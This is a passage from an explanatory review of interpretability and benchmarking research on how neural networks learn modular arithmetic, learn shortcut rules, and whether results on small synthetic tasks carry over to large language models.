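| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Numbers on exactly opposite sides of the circle are the hardest to add, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. The network reduced this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, so that pairs far apart on one circle were closer together on another. The constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with its three main circles.

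Zhong and colleagues also used the factor to distinguish the algorithms by their output scores. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the correct class's score depends only on the difference a − b and near 1 if that difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. As they gradually increased attention from zero, networks switched from pizza-like to clock-like scores, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention.

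Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had embeddings that counted as circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The test for circularity was strict, so some of the other embeddings may have been nearly circular, but others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

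In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU. In both networks, two numbers explained over 99% of the variation within a group. Plotted against each other, these numbers filled a disc, as they would if the network had added two points on a circle. So the supposed clock network was adding positions, just like the pizza network.

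Their explanation rests on a short calculation. Let θₐ and θ_b be the angles that represent a and b, and suppose a hidden unit receives a wave from each with the same phase φ. Then

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

For any φ, the result depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are the coordinates of the two points added together, which equal twice the coordinates of their midpoint. If the phases for a and b are unrelated, the units need four coordinates instead of two, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks where a and b enter the hidden layer through separate weights. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

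The two groups measured different parts of the same networks. Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at the output scores, which depend much more on a − b in one network than in the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the input to the hidden units, where the difference disappears. The networks therefore seem to begin with the same computation and differ in how later steps use the result. Whether they count as using one algorithm or two depends partly on how detailed a description of an algorithm has to be.

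The choice of measurement can also make a familiar algorithm look like a new one. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the ordinary Fourier transform, which takes the numbers in the order suited to addition. When numbers are written as powers of a common base, multiplying them means adding their exponents, so the order suited to multiplication is by exponent. Measured with a transform that uses this order, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 used only a few frequencies, as networks trained on addition do.

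### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Networks with the same algorithm can still differ in how many hidden units, or neurons, carry it out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each on addition modulo 31. For each neuron j in the first hidden layer, they measured the overall size aⱼ of its outgoing weights, since a neuron with tiny outgoing weights hardly affects the answer. They then calculated an effective number of neurons:

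(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

If three neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and a fourth has size 0, the result is 9/3 = 3.

Networks trained with Adam had about 154 effective neurons, and 84 of the 256 were almost unused. When the researchers rescaled the gradients to the same size for every neuron in the layer, without changing their directions, the effective number rose to about 254.

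The cause was the balance between gradients and weight decay. Unlike AdamW, this set-up adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the sum. If a neuron's gradient is small compared with its decay term, its weights shrink until the neuron is nearly unused. Two control experiments support this explanation. Rescaling only the decay term for each neuron spread the computation just as widely. Equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay fixed left the computation concentrated.

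Muon and six other optimisers also produced concentrated circuits, with 47% to 61% of the neurons effectively in use. Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately, reached 99%.

| | Adam | Adam with equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons | 154 | 254 |
| Average test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removed, most harmful first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
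| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication afterwards | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The spread-out network withstood damage better, while the concentrated one was easier to shrink and learned subtraction in 652 epochs, less than half as many as the spread-out network needed. A new network needed 1,410, so prior training on addition helped only the concentrated network. Much of this advantage came from its spare neurons. Removing them before retraining increased the time to learn subtraction to 1,204 epochs. Neither network had an advantage on multiplication, which a new network learned in 1,200 epochs. Multiplication depends on a different ordering of the numbers, so the frequencies learned for addition don't carry over.

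The evidence that both networks use the same algorithm is good but incomplete. In each network, a few frequencies mattered most, and a sum of waves fitted to the network's scores on the training pairs classified every unseen pair correctly. But the waves explained only 57% of the variation in the Adam network's scores and 42% in the equalised network's, far below the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. The unexplained part varied a lot between runs, which is evidence against a second algorithm common to all of them.

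Sager and colleagues also looked for the pizza algorithm and found no sign of it. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.97 in every network that learned the rule. This fits what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found, because these networks receive a and b through separate weights.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

All these networks were trained on a task small enough to test on every possible input, so we know which function each one learned. On larger tasks, a network may learn a shortcut, a rule that agrees with the intended one on the data used but differs on other inputs.

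Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found one in his own experiments. He trained small transformers on sequences of symbols numbered 0 to 63. At some positions, the next symbol was the sum of the previous K symbols modulo 64. He wanted to know how much longer training takes with each additional symbol in the sum, and he measured accuracy on sequences where every position followed the rule.

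Training took 1,738 steps for K = 3 but only 1,175 for K = 4, although the longer sum should be harder. The reason is that neighbouring sums overlap. Suppose K = 3 and a sequence starts with 5, 9, 20. The next symbol is 5 + 9 + 20 = 34, and the one after that is 9 + 20 + 34 = 63. One can also get 63 by doubling 34 and subtracting 5, because moving one place along adds the newest symbol to the sum and drops the oldest. In general,

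next symbol = 2 × (last symbol) − (symbol K + 1 places back), modulo 64

This shortcut needs only two earlier symbols, however large K is. It works whenever the rule produced the last symbol, which was always the case in the original test. If the fourth symbol is a random 50 instead of 34, the true sum is 9 + 20 + 50 = 79, or 15 modulo 64, while the shortcut gives 2 × 50 − 5 = 95, or 31.

Dong then tested the networks at positions where the shortcut fails.

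| K | Training steps | Accuracy where the shortcut fails, relative to where it works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 94% |
| 3 | 1,738 | 11% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 3% |
| 5 | 938 | 3% |
| 6 | 962 | 3% |

For K = 2, the true sum needs only two symbols, so the shortcut doesn't reduce the number needed, and the networks learned the intended rule. For K = 3 and above, they learned the shortcut. At K = 4, their accuracy on inputs where the shortcut fails was 1.5%, about the same as random guessing. Dong withdrew his estimate of how much harder each additional symbol makes the task, because he had been comparing the times taken to learn two different rules.

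He had found similar shortcuts in two other tasks, and he recommends three precautions. The first is to look for equations that link the answers at nearby positions before training. The second is to test the network on inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, and to report that score separately. The third is to use a task that provably has no such shortcut, where possible. In his parity task, for example, he separated the questions with gaps so that one answer gives no information about the next. This kind of design is safer than a separate test, which only rules out shortcuts that someone has thought of.

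Other researchers deliberately add shortcuts to training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes six training sets for models that write out their intermediate steps. In one, the final answer could be predicted from whether it appeared at an even or odd position in the written steps. The test data kept the same task format but removed this link. The models' answers often still followed the shortcut instead of the intended computation.

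A network can also get every training answer right while misreading the inputs. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses a task called MNIST-Half, in which a network reads two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from their sum. The training data contains only a few combinations of digits. Suppose they are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 0 and 1 correctly still gets all four sums right if it reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or if it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. The paper likewise counts three ways of reading the digits that fit the training data, only one of which is intended. A new combination such as 3 + 3 would expose the mistake, but more images of the same combinations would not.

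### Pairs of strings that differ by one symbol

Random test inputs can miss errors even when nobody has planted a shortcut. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring this. It has 1,800 classification tasks, and in each one the network has to decide whether a string belongs to a particular regular language. A regular language, such as parity, is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time.

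Each language has four test sets. Two contain strings no longer than those used in training, and two contain longer strings. For each length range, one set contains random strings and the other contains border pairs. The two strings in a border pair differ by a single insertion, deletion or substitution, but only one of them belongs to the language.

For example, a network might be trained to recognize strings that contain "aa". Random strings with many a's are more likely to contain "aa", so a network that only counts a's could do fairly well on random strings. But "bcaadb" contains "aa" and "bcabadb" does not, although both have two a's. The counting network gives both strings the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

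Van der Poel and colleagues tested three kinds of recurrent network and a transformer. The networks generally did worse on border pairs than on random strings, a difference the researchers call striking. They warn that a high score on random strings can wrongly convince people that a network has learned the rule. This matters less for parity, where every string has a close neighbour in the other class.

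The languages also show that a short description doesn't make a rule easy to learn. The smallest machines that recognise them have between 2 and 613 states, but the number of states was a poor guide to how well the networks did. Every kind of network had difficulty with periodic languages, where membership depends on a count modulo some number. Parity is the simplest case and needs only two states. Networks generally learned rules about adjacent symbols more easily than rules about symbols that may be far apart.

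### Proving accuracy from the weights

Border pairs make a sampled test stricter, but they still cover only some of the inputs. When there are too many inputs to test, one can instead prove from the weights that the network is right on at least a certain share of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this approach on small one-layer transformers that receive K numbers and must output the largest. If each number can take 64 values and K = 10, there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would also prove how accurate it is, but that proof would be impractically long.

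Understanding the algorithm can shorten the proof. If one can show from the weights that the network always pays most attention to the largest number, by at least some margin, and then copies that number to the output, a single argument covers a huge number of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general method in which a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of how the network works, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a poor explanation only makes the guaranteed accuracy lower or the proof longer.

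The guarantee concerns the function the network computes, but a higher guarantee, or one that takes less computation to prove, also indicates that the explanation describes the network's algorithm better. In the experiments on finding the largest number, more faithful explanations led to higher guarantees, and a better understanding of the network made shorter proofs possible.

The method is still limited to very simple networks. Every explanation leaves out small parts of the weights that follow no obvious pattern. A proof has to assume that these parts all push the answer in the wrong direction, although in practice they would mostly cancel out. These worst-case errors add up through the network, so the guaranteed accuracy can fall far below the network's actual accuracy. The networks in the 2024 study had no hidden layer of the kind that does much of the computation in modular addition,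 and the proofs led to no fundamentally new insight into how the networks work.

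## Do the methods that win on small tasks also win on large models?

In *Proben1*, Prechelt (1994) complained that most papers on neural network training tried a new method on three problems or fewer, and that these often included "meaningless synthetic problems" such as parity. He instead offered 15 data sets from 12 fields, on subjects such as cancer and diabetes, and all but one of the sets contained real data.

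Prechelt's main objection was that nobody knew what a result on XOR or parity implied about real tasks. These problems have a simple, exact solution, and a network can solve them perfectly, which rarely happens with real data. A method may also do well on them only because it suits their regularity. Similarly, a classifier built from bell-shaped curves will do well on points that a program has scattered in bell-shaped clouds. Prechelt suspected that some researchers deliberately chose data that suited their methods.

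He still saw a use for artificial data, because researchers who know how the data arose can more easily work out which kinds of problem suit a method. He wanted generated data to imitate realistic processes, alongside results on real data from several fields.

Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, argues for small tasks by comparing them to fruit flies, which geneticists study because they are cheap and breed quickly. His task, MNIST-1D, starts from ten hand-made patterns that look like the digits 0 to 9 when plotted as curves. To make each example, a program shifts and stretches a pattern, adds noise and reduces it to 40 numbers. The network must identify the original digit. The training set has only 4,000 examples, but the task shows differences between types of network much more clearly than MNIST does.

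| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Shuffling the 40 positions in the same way for every example destroys the shapes and removes the network's advantage over non-convolutional networks. This advantage is barely visible on MNIST, where both kinds of network score above 99%.

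Greydanus also reports a result that didn't carry over to larger tasks. He trained one small network to serve as the activation function of another. On MNIST-1D, this learned function clearly beat ReLU, ELU and Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its final test loss was only average. It still lowered the training loss quickly, which he had optimised it to do. He suspects that repeating the process on larger networks and data sets would improve it.

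### Small tasks as a guide to language model design

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Researchers often measure its quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Training many large models to compare their perplexities takes a lot of computation.

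Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tested whether cheap synthetic tasks could predict the outcome. They used six:

- **Recall.** The sequence lists pairs, such as a–b, d–e and f–g. When a appears again, the network must answer b. The pairs change with every sequence, so the network can't memorise them.
- **Fuzzy recall.** The items in each pair can be several tokens long.
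- **Noisy recall.** Irrelevant tokens appear between the pairs.
- **Selective copying.** The network repeats certain tokens in order and skips the rest.
- **Compression.** The network squeezes a sequence into one vector, from which a small second network must recover every token.
- **Memorisation.** The network learns a fixed list of pairs.

They trained 21 small designs with two blocks of layers each. For every task setting, they tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the best. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and compared the lowest perplexity each design could reach with a given amount of computation.

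Some of the designs use attention, which can draw on every earlier token. Others, such as Hyena and Mamba, process long sequences with less computation by using long convolutions or keeping a running summary of fixed size. Designs that alternate attention with one of these other kinds of layer scored 8.1% higher on the small tasks, on average, than designs with only one kind. In the language models, hybrids of Hyena and attention also beat both pure Hyena and pure attention at every compute budget, and worked best with attention in about a quarter of the layers.

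The correlation was strongest among successive versions of Hyena, where perplexity fell roughly in a straight line as the average synthetic score rose, at every budget. A hybrid version of Mamba also beat the original on both measures. The correlation still held between unrelated designs, but was noisier. The memorisation task didn't help predict perplexity, possibly because all the designs scored about the same on it.

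The 500 models are mostly different sizes of about eight designs, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The versions of Hyena also build on one another, and Poli and colleagues had chosen the changes between versions for improving the synthetic scores. The study is therefore good evidence that small tasks can show whether a change improves an existing design, but weaker evidence that researchers can use them to choose between unrelated designs.

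The ranking also depended on the data. When the models read their input one byte at a time, the standard transformer had the worst perplexity at every budget, behind even Hyena and Mamba without any attention. Each design has only one average score on the small tasks, so those scores can't predict both rankings.

### Testing one ability at a time

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) argues that comparisons at the scale most universities can afford are unreliable even when they use real text. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Changing only the random seed shifted their scores by up to 4 percentage points on one common benchmark and 9 on another. Researchers often report differences of around 2 points between designs.

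He therefore built synthetic tasks that met four conditions. A task must require several layers of computation. The network must find the answer without writing out intermediate steps. The test must not depend on inputs longer than those in training, because success on longer inputs varies too much between seeds. Finally, the task must involve an ability that language models need and that tools can't easily replace. Adding ten-digit numbers fails the last condition because a calculator can do it.

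The first condition rules out simple recall and copying, which are among the tasks that Poli and colleagues used. It would also rule out a single modular addition, since one hidden layer can solve it. Allen-Zhu's arithmetic task, Mano, combines many such operations modulo 23. For example, the network might receive

+ × 5 7 − 3 10

which means (5 × 7) + (3 − 10). The result is 35 − 7 = 28, so the answer is 5. The network must learn a table of 23 × 23 entries for each operation and apply the tables in the right order, with up to 16 operations per expression.

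| Task | What the network must do | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | follow a chain of up to 16 links | depth of reasoning |
| Brevo | list everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | breadth of reasoning |
| Capo | store facts from invented biographies | knowledge capacity |
| Mano | evaluate nested arithmetic modulo 23 | use of stored knowledge |
| Lano | produce sequences that obey a grammar with nested rules | handling of structure |

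He used these tasks to develop Canon layers, a small addition to existing designs. Let hₜ be the vector that a network has computed for token t. A Canon layer replaces it with

hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

where training sets the weights w separately for each number in the vector. Each token thus receives information directly from the three tokens before it. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the layers added almost no parameters but made each training step about 12–14% slower in a simple implementation.

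On the small tasks, a standard transformer with Canon layers could follow chains two to four times as long as the original transformer could. It also handled about 30% more breadth in Brevo, and did as well on arithmetic with up to 13 operations as the original did with up to 10. Allen-Zhu attributes this to faster learning. A network learns to follow one link, then two, then more, and the networks with Canon layers moved through these stages sooner. He thinks the original transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

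The next table compares the findings from the synthetic tasks with results from his 1.3-billion-parameter models. "Linear models" here are designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory, such as Mamba2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet.

| Finding on the synthetic tasks | Result in models trained on real text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers bring transformers without position information up to the level of those with it | held |
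| Canon layers bring GLA up to the level of Mamba2 or above | held |
| Mamba2 falls to the level of GLA without its built-in short convolution | held |
| Linear models retrieve information less reliably than transformers | held |
| Gated DeltaNet fails at arithmetic and grammar without its short convolution | hardly any effect |
| Canon layers greatly increase the reasoning depth of standard transformers | not visible |

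The last finding is the most important, but the real-text models were too weak to test it. Allen-Zhu gave them the birth years of three people, told them that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the others was born. Every design scored between 30% and 36%, about what guessing among three years would give. The models couldn't yet combine two facts, so the test couldn't show whether any design improves deep reasoning.

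Allen-Zhu reports that transformers with Canon layers clearly beat those without them when the models have 1 to 8 billion parameters and are trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, though he calls these results preliminary. If they are confirmed, the results on small tasks predicted an advantage that ordinary training at 1.3 billion parameters was too noisy to reveal.

### When the synthetic score points the wrong way

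A design can also do very well on synthetic tasks and badly on text. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) compared several recurrent designs on three of Poli and colleagues' tasks: recall, selective copying and compression. They also had the networks combine long series of rearrangements of five objects, which requires tracking the current order, and trained language models with about 210 million parameters.

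| Design | Recall, copying and compression | Rearrangements | Perplexity | Finding a fact in a long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91.6% | 100% | 31.6 | 23% |
| BD-LRU, block size 4 | 92.4% | 88% | 20.4 | 28% |
| Mamba2 | 84.4% | 26% | 18.7 | 29% |
| DeltaProduct | 91.1% | 14% | 17.2 | 99% |
| DeltaNet | 88.9% | 14% | 16.6 | 99% |

The LSTM had one of the best synthetic scores and by far the worst perplexity. Across all eleven language models, the rank correlation between average score on the three tasks and language modelling quality is about −0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Leaving out the LSTM only raises it to about 0.1. The two best language models had the worst scores in the table on the rearrangements.

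Dubinin and colleagues explain that a model lowers its perplexity on web text mostly by using nearby words and retrieving things mentioned earlier. Predicting a word rarely requires tracking a hidden state, such as the current order of five objects. DeltaNet, which is built for retrieval, found the right fact in a long text 99% of the time, while the LSTM did no better than chance.

The recall task should have revealed this difference, but it was so easy that both designs scored 100%. This supports Allen-Zhu's objection to shallow tasks. The results might differ at other scales, since the largest models here had only 210 million parameters.

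The ability to track a state may still matter for uses that perplexity hardly measures. On a test of spotting corrupted anagrams, where guessing gives 50%, DeltaNet scored 33% and one of the new designs scored 70%. But the rearrangement task didn't predict these results well either, since the LSTM had solved it perfectly and scored only 52% on the anagrams.

Training methods can lose their advantage in the same way. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two existing language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two problems whose answers a program can check: deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and finding the shortest path between them. One method rewarded the model for a correct final answer. The other could also reward or penalize its intermediate steps. The last two columns show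 the average relative improvement on eight tasks outside the training data, such as planning and answering questions that require several facts.

| Model | Synthetic, answer only | Synthetic, steps and answer | Other tasks, answer only | Other tasks, steps and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after worked examples | 80.5% | 96.7% | +6.2% | +2.0% |
| Llama, after worked examples | 59.2% | 93.5% | +36.7% | +36.5% |
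| Llama, without worked examples | 81.7% | 93.2% | +5.6% | +16.3% |

Rewarding the steps won every time on the synthetic problems, often by a wide margin. On the other tasks it won once, lost once and made almost no difference once, so choosing between the two methods by their synthetic scores would have helped little.

Performance also fell sharply on some tasks, which the averages don't show. Llama's improvement of 36.5% comes entirely from one planning task, working out how to rearrange a stack of blocks, where its success rate rose from 7.4% to 37.0%. Of the other seven tasks, Llama got worse at five, improved at one and stayed the same at one. Zhang and colleagues found that training helped most on tasks that resembled the synthetic ones, and planning a series of moves is much like finding a path.

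Simply training a model to imitate worked solutions had similar effects. It raised Qwen's accuracy on the synthetic problems from 36.0% to 70.0% but reduced its accuracy on Knowledge Crosswords, a test of linked factual questions, from 50.4% to 26.8%.

### Optimisers on larger models

Muon outperformed AdamW on modular addition, and at first it seemed to do the same on language models. Several new optimisers, including Muon, were claimed to train language models twice as fast as AdamW.

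*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this advantage came from poor settings for AdamW. Many earlier studies had run it with settings borrowed from GPT-3. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speed-up claimed for many of the new methods.

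In one study, researchers tuned eleven optimisers separately and used them to train models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one to eight times the amount of text given by the Chinchilla guideline, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured speed by the number of tokens a model needed to reach a given loss. The fastest methods were Muon, Soap and Kron, which all work on whole weight matrices. These methods were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

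A speed-up of 1.1 means the model needs about 9% fewer tokens. But matrix methods take up to 10% longer per step in a good implementation, and a 10% increase would cancel the whole gain.

The best matrix method also changed with the length of training. Muon led when there was relatively little text per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio. Rankings also changed during a single run. The loss curves of different optimisers can cross more than once as researchers lower the learning rate, which they usually do towards the end of training. Wen and colleagues therefore compare only models that have finished training.

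A second benchmark ranked the methods differently. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models, including those used for tuning. At 720 million parameters, the best methods were AdEMAMix and MARS, neither of which is a matrix method like Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to Adam, and MARS reduces the noise in the gradients.

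With small batches of about 16,000 tokens, a version of Muon with weight decay did best in the shortest runs. In longer runs, AdEMAMix did best and AdamW caught up with Muon. The original Muon, without weight decay, did worse than AdamW at this batch size. With batches eight times as large, MARS and several other methods improved greatly.

Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Their batches contained at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues used far smaller ones in their most carefully tuned experiments. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so methods that average out noise help more. The learning rates also differed. Wen and colleagues generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for their larger models, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002.

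In both benchmarks, some newer methods still beat a well-tuned AdamW. The developers of the large language model Kimi K2 also trained it with a variant of Muon. So the small-task results were useful for identifying promising methods, but they gave little indication of how much time Muon would save in a large model.

### Adam and ELU since 2018

Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg compared training methods on subtraction modulo a prime and found that Adam and ELU were the best choices overall. AdamW, a close relative of Adam, became the standard optimiser for language models and is still the baseline that new optimisers have to beat.

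This isn't strong evidence that the subtraction task predicted Adam's later success, because Adam was already popular in 2018. Adam's advantage also depends on the field. Semenov and colleagues note that plain stochastic gradient descent often does about as well as AdamW on images, but much worse on language. Choosing an optimiser from the subtraction results would therefore have helped more in language modelling than in computer vision.

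ELU did less well. Many large language models now use gated layers, which multiply two signals together:

V(σ(W₁x) · (W₂x))

Here W₁, W₂ and V are weight matrices. In the common version, SwiGLU, σ is Swish, which multiplies its input z by the sigmoid of z. Like ELU, Swish lets small negative values through. For an input of −0.5, ReLU gives 0, Swish gives −0.19 and ELU gives −0.39. Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg had suggested that this property explained ELU's success. Their explanation may therefore have held up better than ELU itself, although SwiGLU could equally be popular because of the multiplication.

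Allen-Zhu's tasks give some support to the second possibility. Gated layers did noticeably better than standard ones on arithmetic modulo 23 and slightly better on Brevo. But in an earlier study, in which each biography appeared only 100 times, they stored about 30% less knowledge. The choice between them therefore depends on which ability matters more, and a single synthetic task would not have shown this.

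### What decides whether a result carries over

A small task can predict how a method will do on a larger model only if it measures an ability that limits the larger model. Retrieval limited the language models that Dubinin and colleagues trained, so a harder retrieval task might have predicted the models' perplexity much better than the rearrangements did. Testing a method on several tasks is safer than testing it on one, because a method can improve one ability at the expense of others. Mimetic initialisation, a way of choosing starting weights, was designed to help networks with recall and with inputs longer than those in training. Allen-Zhu found that it had no measurable benefit on his tasks and often made results worse.

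The amount of repetition must also be similar. At p = 61, the subtraction networks trained with Adam had seen every pair about 1,700 times by the time they finished. Semenov and colleagues trained their 720-million-parameter models on at most about 49 billion tokens from a collection of 100 billion, so those models didn't have to see any text twice. An optimiser that helps a network move from memorising a small table to learning its rule may help much less when nearly every example is new.

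Repetition can also change the ranking of designs. In the Capo task, a transformer with 32 "experts", of which only a few process each token, could store a tenth as much knowledge as an ordinary transformer when each biography appeared 100 times. The differences between designs shrank when each biography appeared 1,000 times. A researcher who tested only with 1,000 appearances could conclude that design hardly matters, which would be wrong for facts that appear rarely in a language model's training data.

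Testing a method on one small network can't show how its advantage changes with size. Even with two seeds and four learning rates, Allen-Zhu found that smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones on Mano. He therefore tested each design at four sizes and three levels of difficulty on most tasks. Testing at several sizes can also reveal a shrinking advantage before anyone trains a large model. In the study by Wen and colleagues, testing only at 130 million parameters would have overstated Muon's benefit for the larger models.

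## Do large language models learn the way small networks do on these tasks?

Large language models learn only partly the way small networks do on these tasks. They represent numbers partly as waves, much as the small networks do, and some of their skills appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. There is much weaker evidence that they fit their training text first and generalise long afterwards.

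### Waves in a language model's numbers

Networks trained on modular addition often represent numbers as points on circles. Circles could also help a language model with ordinary addition. The full sum doesn't wrap around, but its last digit does, because it is the sum of the last digits modulo 10. For example, a model could work out that 15 + 93 is 108 by finding that the sum lies between 104 and 112 and ends in 8.

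Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found roughly this split in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. Long waves in its answer scores raised the scores of numbers near the correct answer, while short waves raised those of numbers with the right remainder, such as all even numbers when the answer was even.

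To test whether the model needed these waves, the researchers removed them from its attention layers and from its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A short wave here is one that repeats at least every ten numbers or so. The table shows the model's accuracy after the removal.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
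| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the explanation too. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

This model had been fine-tuned on addition, so it might have learned the method then. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had not been fine-tuned on addition, when the prompt included four worked examples. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's mistakes and 73% of Phi-2's. Adding column by column could produce the same errors, so the waves are better evidence of the method than the mistakes are.

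Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning. They described each number from 0 to 99 by nine values: the number itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this description a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

They then tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, replaced its internal vector for that number with the helix version of the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. For comparison, they also inserted the model's own vector for the right number, a version of that vector reduced to the directions in which the vectors vary most, and a polynomial version with no waves.

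| Problem | Model's own vector | Helix | Main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the model's own vector, compared with 37% for the polynomial. On division, the polynomial did as well as the helix, so the waves gave no advantage. The helix therefore describes what GPT-J uses for adding and subtracting quite well, but it leaves out other information the model has about numbers.

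Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm in small networks, so the evidence for a circular representation is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of adding.

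### One algorithm or many partial rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide. In their account, the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that each favour some answers.

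When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties of a single input, such as whether the first number is even. Together, these neurons raise the score of 158 above the rest, though no single neuron's rule gives the answer.

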